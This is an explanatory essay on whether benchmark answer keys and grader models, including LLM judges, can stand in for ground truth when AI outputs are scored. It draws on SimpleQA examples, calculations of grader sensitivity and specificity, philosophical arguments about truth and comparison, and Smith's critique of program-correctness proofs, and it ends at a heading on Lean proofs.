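# Whether benchmarks and grader models can stand in for ground truth when evaluating AI outputs

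## What ground truth is and how an AI output gets its grade

Ground truth is the fact that makes an AI output right or wrong. If someone asks a language model (a program such as GPT-5 that writes text in reply to text) what year a bridge opened, the ground truth is the year it actually opened. Evaluators seldom check every answer against the facts. They run the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring procedure, and usually store a reference answer for each task. Together, the reference answers form the answer key. The grader is the person, program or second language model that judges each output. Researchers often call a language model used this way an LLM judge (LLM stands for "large language model"). The score summarises the grader's verdicts, and most readers take it as roughly the share of questions on which the model had the facts right.

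That reading is valid only if the answer key matches the facts and the grader grades the outputs correctly. These conditions are easy to overlook because machine-learning researchers use "ground truth" for both the facts and the answer key.

### Three things called ground truth

The term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, where it meant information that people got by measuring at ground level instead of interpreting an image from above. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) dates that use to the 1960s. In machine learning, the term has come to mean three different things. For a scan of a patient's lung, it can mean whether the patient has a malignant tumour, what the radiologists concluded (the best available determination of that fact), or the label "malignant" in a dataset. Radiologists can be mistaken, and a sound finding can still be entered in the dataset under the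 wrong label.

Published papers use the term "ground truth" inconsistently. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) found that some recent papers use it for the best available measure of external validity, and others for whatever the labellers label. *Approaching Peak Ground Truth* (2023) is stricter, arguing that trained experts' annotations can serve as a "gold standard" but are not ground truth, because experts make random and systematic errors. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "ground truth process" for the procedure by which evaluators decide whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false. Although the name suggests the fact itself, the process produces the evaluators' determination, which the paper notes can be wrong even on supposedly settled questions.

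Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate terms for a quantity's true value and the value people agree to use. The vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines a *true quantity value* as a value consistent with the definition of a quantity. In practice, nobody can know this value. The vocabulary also defines a value that people attribute to a quantity by agreement for working purposes, such as 9.80665 metres per second squared for the acceleration of free fall. The agreed value is sometimes an estimate of the true one.

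Högberg and colleagues argue that every ground truth is a human construction. This is right about labels, which depend on people's choices, as their examples show. The makers of a widely used mushroom dataset took their information from a field guide and classed mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous, and nobody can now tell from the data which ones those were. A catalogue of craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if an earlier image showed the spot without it, so some fresh craters are probably labelled "not fresh". But that description makes sense only if a crater can be fresh whatever its label, and the examples don't show that a crater's age depends on anyone's choices.

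### One question, from fact to score

SimpleQA is a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was built. A team at Google cleaned it and cut it to 1,000 questions, as described in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). One of the questions is how many kilometres long the Cape Town Cycle Tour was in 1989.

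The fact is the length of the course that year, which no one at OpenAI measured. An "AI trainer", OpenAI's term for a human annotator, wrote the question, found an answer and linked to a supporting web page. A different trainer then answered independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. So the expert's belief in this chain comes from reading a web page. Pages can be wrong or contradict one another. Wei and colleagues mention two reputable sites that give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Two sites that agree may also have copied from a common source.

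The belief then becomes a reference answer, in this case "105 km". A short string usually leaves out part of the belief. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015, so a grader using an answer key that lists only one of those years would mark the other wrong. Similarly, the distance between two cities depends on whether you drive or fly.

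The model then answers the question. One model replied that organisers had shortened the 1989 race to 103 kilometres because of extreme heat. A model can fail at this step because it lacks the relevant information or because it interprets the question differently from how its author intended.

OpenAI's grader, a language model that is given the question, the reference answer and the output, was told to require numbers correct to the last significant figure, and it marked 103 as incorrect. Haas and colleagues rewrote the reference answer as "105 km", with an acceptable range of 103 to 107, and the verdict on the same output became "correct" although the facts about the race were the same. An acceptable range can also let false answers pass. Another question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and the acceptable range is 2,006,000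 to 2,217,157. A reply of 2,111,532 passes, even though it is false if the reference answer is right.

The last step is turning verdicts into a score. After Haas and colleagues added ranges to the numeric reference answers, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same number of questions. Because models may decline to answer, the score also depends on how the verdicts are summarised. In the 2024 results of Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. Of the questions each model attempted, GPT-4o got 38.0% right and Claude 44.5%. A reader's judgement of which model knows more facts, or is safer to ask, therefore depends on which percentage they use.

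A check by Wei and colleagues shows that an "incorrect" grade can have different causes. They had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect. Of those 56 grades, 15 were the grader's mistakes, and 13 were given because the trainer had answered incompletely or misread a source. The other 28 came from problems with the questions and reference answers, which led Wei and colleagues to estimate that around 3% of the items were faulty. They examined only the answers marked incorrect, so this check could not have found wrong answers that the grader had marked correct.

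### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a program that looks for an exact match. If the question is how many games a basketball player appeared in, it accepts "25" and rejects "twenty-five". A rule-based grader is more flexible. It might extract the number from a sentence about the longitude of Lilongwe and accept any value between 33.7586 and 33.8022. An executable test suits outputs that can be run. To grade a function that sorts lists, the grader runs it on prepared lists and checks the results.

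People also grade AI outputs on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users read replies from two anonymous models to the same prompt and vote for the better one. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave the same pairs of replies to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it which reply was better. The grader model had no reference answer and relied on what it learned in training.

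Grading is easier in principle when the grader model has a reference answer, since it only needs to compare two pieces of text. The SimpleQA grader works this way, and the design is still in use. *Cortex* (2026) instructs its grader to grade each answer "against the gold target". But a grader with a reference answer may still have to judge claims that the reference doesn't cover. Under the *Cortex* instructions, an answer is incorrect if it "adds a false claim", and a gold target of "105 km" contains nothing about the weather in 1989, so the grader has to use information from its training to judge the claim about extreme heat. Haas and colleagues avoid this problem by having their grader ignore extra information unless it contradicts the reference answer, but then a model isn't penalized for adding invented details that don't contradict it.

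### Sensitivity and specificity

A grader can reject correct outputs or accept wrong ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. Sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects.

A grader's sensitivity and specificity can differ widely. *HALLMARK* (2026) is a benchmark for tools that check whether the citations in a text refer to real publications. Three language models labelled 132 citations, and their majority vote was right on 97.5% of the 80 fabricated ones (the specificity, if accepting a citation means calling it real) and 32.7% of the 52 real ones (the sensitivity). The overall accuracy of 72% does not show that almost all the errors were on real citations. Those 52 citations were hard cases that the benchmark itself had at first wrongly labelled as fabricated, so the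 low sensitivity does not carry over to ordinary citations.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 grades 1,000 outputs from each of two models. The stronger model is correct on 70% of its outputs and the weaker on 20%.

| | Stronger model (700 correct) | Weaker model (200 correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 665 | 190 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 35 | 10 |
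| Wrong outputs accepted | 60 | 160 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 240 | 640 |
| Reported score | 72.5% | 35% |
| Wrong outputs among those accepted | 8.3% | 46% |

The stronger model's score is off by 2.5 points and the weaker model's by 15, with the same grader. The general rule, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets it out, is

reported score = (true accuracy × sensitivity) + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity).

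For this grader, the reported score is 0.20 plus 0.75 times the true accuracy. A model that gets everything wrong scores 20%, and one that gets everything right scores 95%. Lee and colleagues show that imperfect graders generally overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones. Here the reported score is too high when true accuracy is below 80%, too low when it is above 80%, and correct only at 80%.

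### Ranking, estimating and certifying

People want different things from a grader, and whether these figures are good enough depends on which.

The grader's errors matter less to someone who only wants to know which model is better. They shrink the true gap of 50 points to 37.5 but preserve the order. This holds for any pair of models as long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1 and are the same for both models. The second condition is the bigger concern. Suppose a third model is correct on 66% of the tasks, but its mistakes are so plausible that the grader catches only 65% of them. Its reported score is 74.6%, which ranks it above the model that is correct on 70%. A ranking therefore needs evidence that the grader's error rates are similar for all the models compared. Lee and colleagues found that the raw verdicts of grader models can distort the order that human votes produce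 on Chatbot Arena.

A good ranking of systems is poor evidence that an automatic evaluator agrees with people on individual labels. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel et al., 2025) cites work on conversational systems in which automatic evaluation ranked the systems exactly as people did, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61 depending on the metric.

To estimate how often a model is correct, an evaluator has to know the grader's sensitivity and specificity on outputs of this kind, and then correct the score for them. Measuring those two rates requires some outputs whose correctness is known by a more reliable method. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that trusted labels are needed to find out how often a judge's verdicts match the truth, and that a reliability statistic can't replace them because errors that cluster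 together can raise it. Few evaluators seem to correct scores this way. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the grader's output as ground truth or apply rough fixes such as varying the prompt.

Certifying a single output is harder still. An answer that the grader accepts has about a 92% chance of being correct if it comes from the stronger model, but only about 54% if it comes from the weaker one. The grader and the verdict are the same in both cases, so a user cannot tell from the verdict alone how far to trust the answer. An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates exactly can correct the weaker model's score from 35% to the true 20%, but still cannot tell which 160 of the 350 accepted outputs are wrong. Identifying them requires evidence about each particular output, such as a source that someone has checked.

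### Tasks with no fact beyond people's judgements

All of this assumes that there is a fact for the grader to be right or wrong about. Disagreement among people doesn't prove that there isn't one (the section on agreement between graders covers raters who disagree). Nixon left the Naval Reserve on a particular date, whatever date websites give. Other disagreements come from ambiguous wording. Evans and colleagues point out that "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true of height and false of volume, so the claim can be graded once someone specifies which they mean. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) separates errors from disputable statements in fact-checking benchmarks. Annotators reviewed cases where the grader model and the stored label disagreed, decided whether the label was wrong, the model was wrong or the statement was open to dispute, and put the disputable statements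 in a separate dataset.

Other questions have more than one right answer. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which some questions have a unique answer and others ask for any one of several, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. From a third group of questions, they removed so much context that the only correct response is to ask what the question means. A grader that expects one fixed string would mark good responses wrong in the second and third groups.

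On matters of style, users' votes are more or less the ground truth. If users prefer one reply because it reads better, their votes miss nothing about which reply reads better, except perhaps what other users, or the same users on another day, would have preferred. Lee and colleagues accordingly define a model's true win rate on Chatbot Arena by human votes. A grader model can still mispredict those votes, and the formula for the reported score applies as before, with the share of people who prefer the reply in place of the true accuracy. The choice of people takes the place of factual error as the weakness of human judgments. Högberg and colleagues note that OpenAI used 40 contractors to fit a version of GPT-3 to human preferences, and that its researchers described them as "clearly not representative" of the people the models would affect.

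Chatbot Arena users also ask about facts such as dates and distances, and some will vote for a fluent but false reply. That vote accurately records which reply the user preferred, but it is a grading error when used to judge which reply was correct.

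## The argument that representations can only be compared with other representations

A score is only as good as the answer key behind it, so it matters how anyone could find out whether the key matches the facts. The trainers who checked SimpleQA's reference answers compared them with web pages. Someone who doubts a web page can look up the race organisers' records, but those are also words and numbers on a page. According to an old philosophical argument, no further check would be different, because people can compare a representation only with other representations, never with the world. If the argument is sound, nobody has ever graded an answer against the facts. "Representation" here means anything that presents the world as being a certain way, such as a sentence, a belief, a map or a thermometer reading.

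### The argument and its sources

The argument has four premises:

1. A claim is true if and only if it corresponds to the facts.
2. To know that a claim is true, a person has to establish that it corresponds to the facts.
3. To establish that, the person has to compare the claim with the fact itself.
4. People reach facts only through further representations, such as perceptions, beliefs and records.

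The argument's conclusion is that nobody can ever establish that a claim is true. This follows only with the further, easily missed assumption that someone who reaches a fact through a representation has not reached the fact itself.

Vanzo, in *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument*, finds versions of this reasoning in writers from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus to John Dewey and Hilary Putnam. A well-known version appears in the *Jäsche Logic* (1800), a handbook that Gottlob Benjamin Jäsche compiled on Immanuel Kant's behalf, and in transcripts of Kant's lectures. The argument is that if truth is the agreement of my knowledge with its object, I have to compare the two to tell whether my knowledge is true. But I can do that only by knowing the object. Since the object is outside me and the knowledge is in me, I can judge only whether my knowledge of the object agrees with my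 knowledge of the object. The handbook's illustration is a man who makes a statement in court and calls a witness whom nobody knows. The witness tries to establish his own credibility by insisting that the man who called him is honest.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), called the idea of a confrontation between beliefs and reality absurd, because we cannot get outside our skins to find out what is causing our beliefs. He accepted that the sensation of seeing a green light flash causes someone to believe that a green light is flashing, but he denied that it justifies the belief. In his view "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief". He argued that anything between the light and the belief either merely causes the belief, and so gives no justification, or delivers information, which may be false.

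Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrates the problem in section 265 of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone who is unsure when a train leaves tries to check his memory by picturing the timetable. Wittgenstein objects that this is no check unless the picture is itself correct. He compares the man to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true, though the copies agree only because they came off the same press.

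The newspaper example supports the general argument less than it may seem to. The traveller's mistake is to consult his memory twice when he could have gone to the station and read the timetable. Likewise, the newspaper buyer could have bought a different paper with its own reporters, or visited the scene. Wittgenstein objects that the check isn't independent of what it is supposed to check, and this objection makes sense only if other checks are independent. Kant and Davidson also rejected scepticism and thought that people know a great deal about the world, but they disagreed about which premise to reject.

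### What truth is and how people test for it

Premise 1 is the correspondence theory of truth, in which truth consists in a relation between a claim and the world. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's (2018) example, "a cat is on the mat" is true when a cat is sitting there, and stops being true once the cat walks away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth*, a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments found that 50.8% accepted or leaned towards this theory. Another 24.8% favoured deflationary theories, on which the truth of "snow is white" is nothing more than snow's being white.

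Some philosophers have taken the argument as a reason to give up the correspondence theory, but doing so doesn't obviously help. A deflationist still has to find out whether snow is white, and someone who thinks that people have access only to representations can ask, without using the word "truth", how anyone could find that out.

Premise 2 is more doubtful, because it confuses what truth is with how people test for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with water. Water is H2O, but people knew that the Nile contained water long before anyone knew any chemistry, and a person can find out whether the liquid in a glass is water by tasting it or asking someone reliable. Similarly, a claim can be true because it corresponds to a fact, even if the person who knows it has never thought about correspondence. A cyclist who rode the Cape Town course with a working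 odometer can know that it was 105 kilometres long without comparing a sentence about its length with the road.

The premise also seems to confuse knowing something with knowing that one knows it. On the usual definitions, a person knows that the course was 105 kilometres long if it was that long and the person believes so with good enough justification. Showing that the belief meets these conditions is a further task.

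If we can know something without inspecting how our belief corresponds to the fact, something else must still separate knowledge from a lucky guess. One answer is a reliable link between the belief and the fact. David Armstrong, in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), compared a person who knows something by perception to a good thermometer. When the temperature is 20 degrees, the thermometer reads 20, and it would have read 15 if the temperature had been 15. This link holds whether or not anyone examines it.

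Laurence BonJour objected to theories of this kind with the case of a man who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no reason to think that he has it, or that anyone could. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York. Many people hesitate to say that he knows this, since from his own point of view the belief is a hunch. Even if he does know it, the objection matters for evaluators, because an evaluator who publishes a score asks others to rely on a grader. They reasonably want evidence that the grader is reliable, so an unexamined link isn't enough for a benchmark, though it may be enough for a cyclist to know how far she rode.

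### Whether looking is a way of comparing

That leaves premises 3 and 4. Nobody can compare a claim with a fact if that means laying the two side by side, like a copy of a photograph and its original. But people also use the phrase for ordinary checks, such as looking at the mat to see whether the cat is on it. Vanzo defines comparison in this second way, as checking whether some reliable information about the object supports the claim.

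Premise 4 then has to mean that no information is reliable enough. The usual reason given is that all information is fallible, because people dream, misread dials and mistake one thing for another. As Vanzo sets out the argument, a person checks a judgement by relying on other judgements that come from the senses. Those may be wrong, so the person has no stronger reason to believe them than to believe the one being checked.

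The last step doesn't follow. A surveyor's measurement of a race course and a stranger's guess at its length are both fallible, but the measurement may be out by a few metres and the guess by twenty kilometres. If they disagree, it would be unreasonable to treat them as equally good. The court in Kant's example has no reason to believe the witness because nobody knows anything about him, but courts also hear witnesses they know a good deal about.

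Similarly, reaching facts *through* representations doesn't mean reaching *only* representations. A person who phones her sister hears her through a microphone, a network and a loudspeaker, but it doesn't follow that she has talked only to a telephone. In *The Plato Cult* (1991), David Stove ridiculed arguments that conclude, from the truism that we know things only by our own ways of knowing them, that we cannot know them as they are.

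Davidson's version of the premise is harder to dismiss because it rests on a claim about reasons. He thinks a sensation can cause a belief but cannot support it. John McDowell replied in *Mind and World* (1994) that if experience only causes beliefs and never gives a reason for them, then thinking has no rational contact with the world it is about. In his account, experience already presents things as being a certain way. A person sees *that* the light is green, and this is also what she then believes, so her experience can be her reason for the belief.

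Davidson can answer with the second half of his dilemma, that if an experience has content that can support a belief, that content can also be false. McDowell accepts that experience sometimes misleads, but denies that this stops it from giving us the fact itself when it doesn't mislead. A person who sees a green light and a person who hallucinates one may be unable to tell their situations apart, but only the first has the light in view. Davidson also seems to need a further argument that experience never justifies belief, because a sensation that causes a belief could also be a reason for it.

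The disagreement between McDowell and Davidson matters little for evaluation. McDowell holds that someone who looks at the light gains a reason directly, while Davidson holds that the light causes her to form a new belief, which is her reason. Both accept that she is better placed after looking than before. Both can also explain that buying another copy of the newspaper is different because the event in the story has no new effect on the reader.

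Kant rejected premise 4 too, for a different reason. On Vanzo's reading, he thought that people can check a judgement about an object by looking for support from judgements that their senses prompt and that fit into the causal order. This is how people tell dreams from waking life, since the events of a dream don't connect with what comes before and after it. Kant believed that the method works only if objects in space and time depend on the mind, a claim that is hard to accept and that George Berkeley had made earlier in a different form. Someone who rejects that claim can still use the method, but cannot refute a sceptic who supposes that all our experience misleads us at once. Perhaps nobody can, but an evaluator doesn't need to refute that sceptic to find out whether a particular reference answer is right.

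### Coherence as a way out

Some philosophers accepted that people can compare beliefs only with beliefs, and concluded that truth itself must be a relation among beliefs, a view called the coherence theory of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* (1996) describes several versions. The more plausible ones require that the other beliefs entail a claim, or that the claim and the beliefs help to explain each other. Consistency isn't enough, because two claims that contradict each other may each be consistent with the same beliefs, and both would then be true. Theorists also differ over whether the beliefs that count are, for example, those people actually hold, those they would hold at the end of inquiry, or those of an omniscient being.

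The logical positivists Carl Hempel and Otto Neurath argued for the coherence theory of truth from the premise that we cannot get outside our beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the theory doesn't follow. If nobody could know whether a claim corresponds to reality, it might still correspond, in which case it would be a truth that nobody can know. Coherence also isn't clearly easier to establish than correspondence, because somebody would have to survey all of a person's beliefs to find out whether one coheres with the rest.

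Bertrand Russell made the best-known objection in 1907: many incompatible stories are each coherent. In the encyclopaedia's example, the claim that Jane Austen died in her bed fits with one set of propositions, and the claim that she was hanged for murder fits with another. A novelist could make the second set as detailed as anyone liked. A coherence theorist can't choose the first set on the grounds that it corresponds to the facts.

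The standard reply is that truth is coherence with propositions that people believe, and nobody believes the story about the gallows. Ralph Walker asked in response what makes it true that people believe one set of propositions and not the other. If the answer is coherence, the gallows story can include the claim that everybody believes it. If the answer is that people just do believe the one set, a plain fact seems to have made a claim true. Coherence theorists respond that they can admit this fact without making it a condition of truth. Their theory may then be consistent, but it still relies on a fact about the world to pick out the right story.

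The coherence theory also has trouble with truths on which nobody has any evidence. Austen wrote some particular number of sentences on 17 November 1807, though no claim about the number coheres with anyone's beliefs. Coherence theorists answer that this begs the question, since the two sides disagree about whether truth can go beyond belief. But it seems hard to accept that it can't for ordinary facts about the past, since the 1989 Cape Town race would still have had a length if every record of it disappeared.

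Putnam for a time held a more moderate view. Brons (2016), in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification*, explains that Putnam tied truth to what people would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions and required beliefs to fit with experience as well as with each other. Putnam noticed that truth can't be the same as actual justification, since a statement can lose its justification but not its truth.

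Davidson took truth to be correspondence with the way things are, although his title suggests a coherence theory of truth. Brons reads him as offering a coherence theory of justification. Davidson granted that coherence doesn't guarantee truth, but argued that it is good evidence of truth because most of anyone's beliefs must be true. For example, an interpreter who knows nothing of a speaker's language might notice that the speaker assents to a certain sentence whenever a rabbit runs by, and take the sentence to be about rabbits. Since the interpreter works out what the speaker believes from what causes the belief, he will find the speaker mostly right, at least about plain matters like rabbits. To address the possibility that both are wrong, Davidson asked his readers to imagine an omniscient interpreter who uses the same method and would also find them largely right. If this argument works,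 massively false belief is impossible, as the London Review of Books' *Truth and Interpretation* remarks.

Davidson later dismissed the omniscient interpreter as a "sortie into science fiction" and relied on the idea that two people can only understand each other if the same things in a shared world cause their beliefs. Bueno, in *Davidson and Skepticism*, argues that the theory doesn't answer the sceptic. Even if it does, it gives little reason to trust a particular answer in an answer key, because Davidson's conclusion is about beliefs in bulk, and he says outright that any one of them may be false. His presumption of truth is also strongest for simple beliefs about things in plain view, whereas benchmark authors look for questions that models get wrong. A person can be mistaken about the length of a bicycle race in 1989 without this affecting any of their other beliefs.

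Coherence among a benchmark's items is even weaker evidence that its answers are correct. Someone could write a thousand questions about the history of an invented country, with mutually consistent reference answers, and a model that had read that history would score full marks. Kant criticized the philosopher Christian Wolff on similar grounds. According to Vanzo, he admired Wolff's work as an example of systematic philosophy but thought it was full of false principles.

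### Putnam's argument about what words stand for

Putnam's model-theoretic argument often comes up in the same discussions, but it is about what makes a name like "Cape Town" stand for a particular city at all. The comparison argument assumes that the name stands for the city and is about how people can check what they say about the place.

His *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) gives a simple relative of the argument, which swaps what names stand for. Suppose "Cape Town" stands for Pretoria and "Pretoria" stands for Cape Town. Suppose also that the predicates change to compensate, so that "is on the coast" applies to Pretoria and to every coastal place except Cape Town. "Cape Town is on the coast" is still true, because the predicate now applies to Pretoria, and "Pretoria is on the coast" is still false. If every other predicate changes in the same way, every sentence of the language keeps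 its truth value. So a complete list of the true sentences would not settle what any of the words stand for.

The full argument, which Putnam developed in "Models and Reality" (1980) and related papers, goes further:

1. Imagine an ideal theory, one that is consistent and fits every observation that anyone could make.
2. Model theory, the branch of logic that studies how formal sentences can be interpreted, guarantees that a consistent theory in standard logic comes out true of some collection of objects. With some mild assumptions, that collection can have exactly as many members as the world.
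3. Pair those objects one to one with the things in the world, and let each word stand for whatever the pairing gives it. The ideal theory now comes out true of the world.
4. A realist will protest that this is not what the words really mean, and that on their real meaning the theory might still be false. Putnam asks what makes the real meaning the real one. The fit with observation doesn't, because the new interpretation can preserve it. An explanation of what we intended doesn't either, because it consists of more words, which someone could reinterpret in the same way.

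Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory might be false.

Defenders of causal theories of reference reply that a name's history determines what it refers to. People named a settlement under Table Mountain "Cape Town" and passed the name on to others, and Pretoria played no part in this. Putnam responded that "cause" is just another word, and that it too could stand for something else. But this seems to miss the point. Causal theorists claim that the causal connection itself fixes the reference of a name, whether or not anyone adds the sentence "names refer to their causes" to their theory.

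The causal reply has a real difficulty, though, because every word has too many causes. In another essay, *The Second Person*, Davidson asks why we say that a dog responds to a bell, when we could equally say that it responds to the vibrating air beside its ears or the stimulation of its nerves. He answers that we, who watch the dog, naturally group ringings of bells together but not the patterns in the air.

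David Lewis argued in "Putnam's Paradox" (1984) that what a word stands for depends partly on the world, because some properties mark real similarities between things and others are gerrymandered. Being on the coast, for example, is a fairly natural property, while being either Pretoria or a coastal place other than Cape Town is not. Lewis held that, other things being equal, a word stands for the more natural candidate, which rules out the swapped interpretation. His view requires believing in an objective ranking of properties that helps to determine what people mean without their doing anything about it. Brons quotes Putnam as calling the idea that nature itself determines what our words stand for "totally unintelligible".

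Which of them is right hardly affects grading. Under the swap, every reference answer and every output keeps its truth value, so every correct verdict remains correct. The full argument concerns theories that fit all possible observations, and no answer key comes close to that. If an answer key gives the wrong length for a race, that entry conflicts with what a measuring wheel would have shown, so it is wrong by both Putnam's standard and the realist's.

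### What follows for grading

In its sceptical form, the comparison argument applies to every grader. A radiologist looking at a scan and a pathologist examining the tissue under a microscope both form beliefs about a tumour, and a thermometer gives a reading, not the temperature itself. If having access only to representations disqualified a grader, it would disqualify all of them. Someone who distrusts a grader model because it "only compares text with text" therefore can't use this argument to prefer a panel of experts.

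There may still be good reasons to prefer the experts, and they lie in how a verdict depends on the fact. A thermometer's reading changes when the temperature does. Now suppose that the organisers had laid out a course of 98 kilometres in 1989, and that the web pages had still given 105. The reference answer would have been the same, and so would the verdict on every output. A grader that compares outputs with that answer has no link to the road except through the person who wrote the web page. A human grader who works from the same answer key is in the same position as the model. By contrast, when a program runs a function on a list of numbers, the result depends on what the function actually does with that list, although someone still has to decide what result it ought to give. (Brian Cantwell Smith's related point, that a proof ties a program to a model of the world and not to the world,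 belongs to the section on specifications.)

A modest version of the argument survives all the objections. When an output and a reference answer make the same claim, they are either both true or both false. A match alone therefore can't show that the output is true, because it can't show that the reference answer is true. A mismatch doesn't show which answer, if either, is true. A model answered that the course was 103 kilometres long, and the reference answer was 105. If the true length was 105, the model was wrong. If it was 103, the grader rejected a true answer. If it was 110, both answers were false.

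Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 30 of them with false reference answers, and its grader never makes a mistake in comparing two answers. A model that knew all the facts would score 97%, while a model that had learned its answers from the same faulty pages the benchmark's author used would score 100%. Running the grader again, or giving the same key to a second, more capable grader model, would leave both scores unchanged, because neither step checks the key against the facts.

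The same holds for a grader model that has no reference answer and relies on what it learned in training. If it accepts an output, the output matches the answer the grader would produce. Whether that match is evidence that the output is true depends on how often the grader is right about questions of this kind, which the grader's confidence in its verdict isn't enough to establish.

Agreement can sometimes support a reference answer. The match would do so here if the model had got its figure from a source independent of the author's. How much support it gave would depend on whether the sources really were independent, which the section on agreement between graders discusses. A more direct check is to find better evidence, such as the organisers' survey of the route. The survey is also a representation, but an evaluator can have reasons to trust it that don't come from the answer key. The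 section on circularity considers whether such reasons must ultimately depend on using an instrument to establish its own reliability.

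## Correctness relative to a specification: proofs and software tests

In computer science, a specification is an explicit statement of what a program should do. It can be a set of tests, a formula or a theorem written in a formal language. Tests try a program on a few inputs, while a mathematical proof can show that the program meets its specification on every input. Such a proof is about as strong a verdict as any grader could give, but the specification itself may be wrong.

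### What a proof of correctness covers

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station had detected its own radar signals reflecting off the rising moon. The people who met to assess the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. *The Limits of Correctness* (Brian Cantwell Smith, 1985) argues that proving the system's program correct would not have prevented the false alarm.

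In Smith's account, people designing such a system first form a model of the part of the world it has to deal with, which includes some features and ignores the rest. They then write a specification, which describes what the system should do, and a program, which sets out how to do it. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. But the specification and the program are both written in terms of the same model, so if that model includes missiles but no moon, the two can agree perfectly while the station reports the moon as an attack. Smith therefore thinks that computer scientists should call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Simulations have the same limit because they are also based on the model.

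In his other example, a programmer knows exactly what she wants but fails to write it down, whereas the designers of the warning system had not thought of the moon. She wants to factor a number C, and specifies that her program should return numbers A and B whose product is C. She proves that the program meets the specification, tries it on 14 expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. The proof is correct, since 1 times 14 is 14. She adds the condition that neither number may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14.

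Specifications can also be too strict. Smith imagines a company that orders refrigerators and specifies an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees. A good refrigerator would fail that requirement if a customer put a running toaster inside, although a cold plastic bag could meet that requirement alone.

### How much of the argument survives

In *Limiting Program Verification*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin agrees with Smith that a proof doesn't guarantee that a program will do what people intend, and says that almost everyone in software engineering agrees too. Like Smith, he thinks the weak point is the requirements. But he rejects Smith's general conclusion that, because every system rests on a partial model, proofs can never establish that a system does what it should.

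One of his objections is that leaving things out is not the same as getting things wrong. A scale model of an aircraft differs from the aircraft in size and weight, so engineers have to ask how far its behaviour carries over. Counting five oranges in a bowl ignores nearly everything about them, but the count is exact. The objection seems right, and Smith gives little argument for his claim that all abstraction does "violence" to its subject. But the objection doesn't resolve the moon example. The designers' assumptions about missiles may all have been true, and the system would still have failed because the moon also reflected radar.

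Ladkin also uses a version of the comparison argument, taken from George Berkeley, against Smith. If designers had access to the world only through their models, they could never find out whether a model resembled anything. But engineers can compare a model aircraft with a real one, so they have some access to the real one and could sometimes describe it directly in the specification. This argument counts against anyone who thinks we have access to the world only through models, but it isn't clear that Smith does. He points out that a robot reaching for a wheel on a conveyor belt gets feedback on whether its internal representation was accurate. He objects that a proof of correctness includes no such check.

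The strongest objection to Smith's universal conclusion comes from mathematics. If a program's job is to find the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, people can check the requirement itself, because it is purely a mathematical function. A proof then shows that the program does what it should, as long as the hardware works. Smith had accepted that mathematics is a relatively unproblematic case, so his conclusion was too strong by his own account.

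People can write the wrong specification even in mathematics, as the factoring example shows, but there they can find the mistake by reasoning. If the programmer asked for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is C, she would quickly see that no such pair exists for 13, so she must also say what the program should do with primes. The designers at Thule needed to observe the sky, because they could not have established by reasoning alone that they had listed everything that reflects radar.

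The part of Smith's argument that still holds is that a proof gives assurance about the world only to the extent that people have separate reasons to trust the specification. The logician Jon Barwise came to much the same view in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), during a dispute over whether anyone can prove anything about a physical computer. He used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. He judged that models of computers are unusually good and that models of users and surroundings are much worse, so a proof about a program may be trustworthy when a proof about the whole system is not.

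### What a Lean proof certifies

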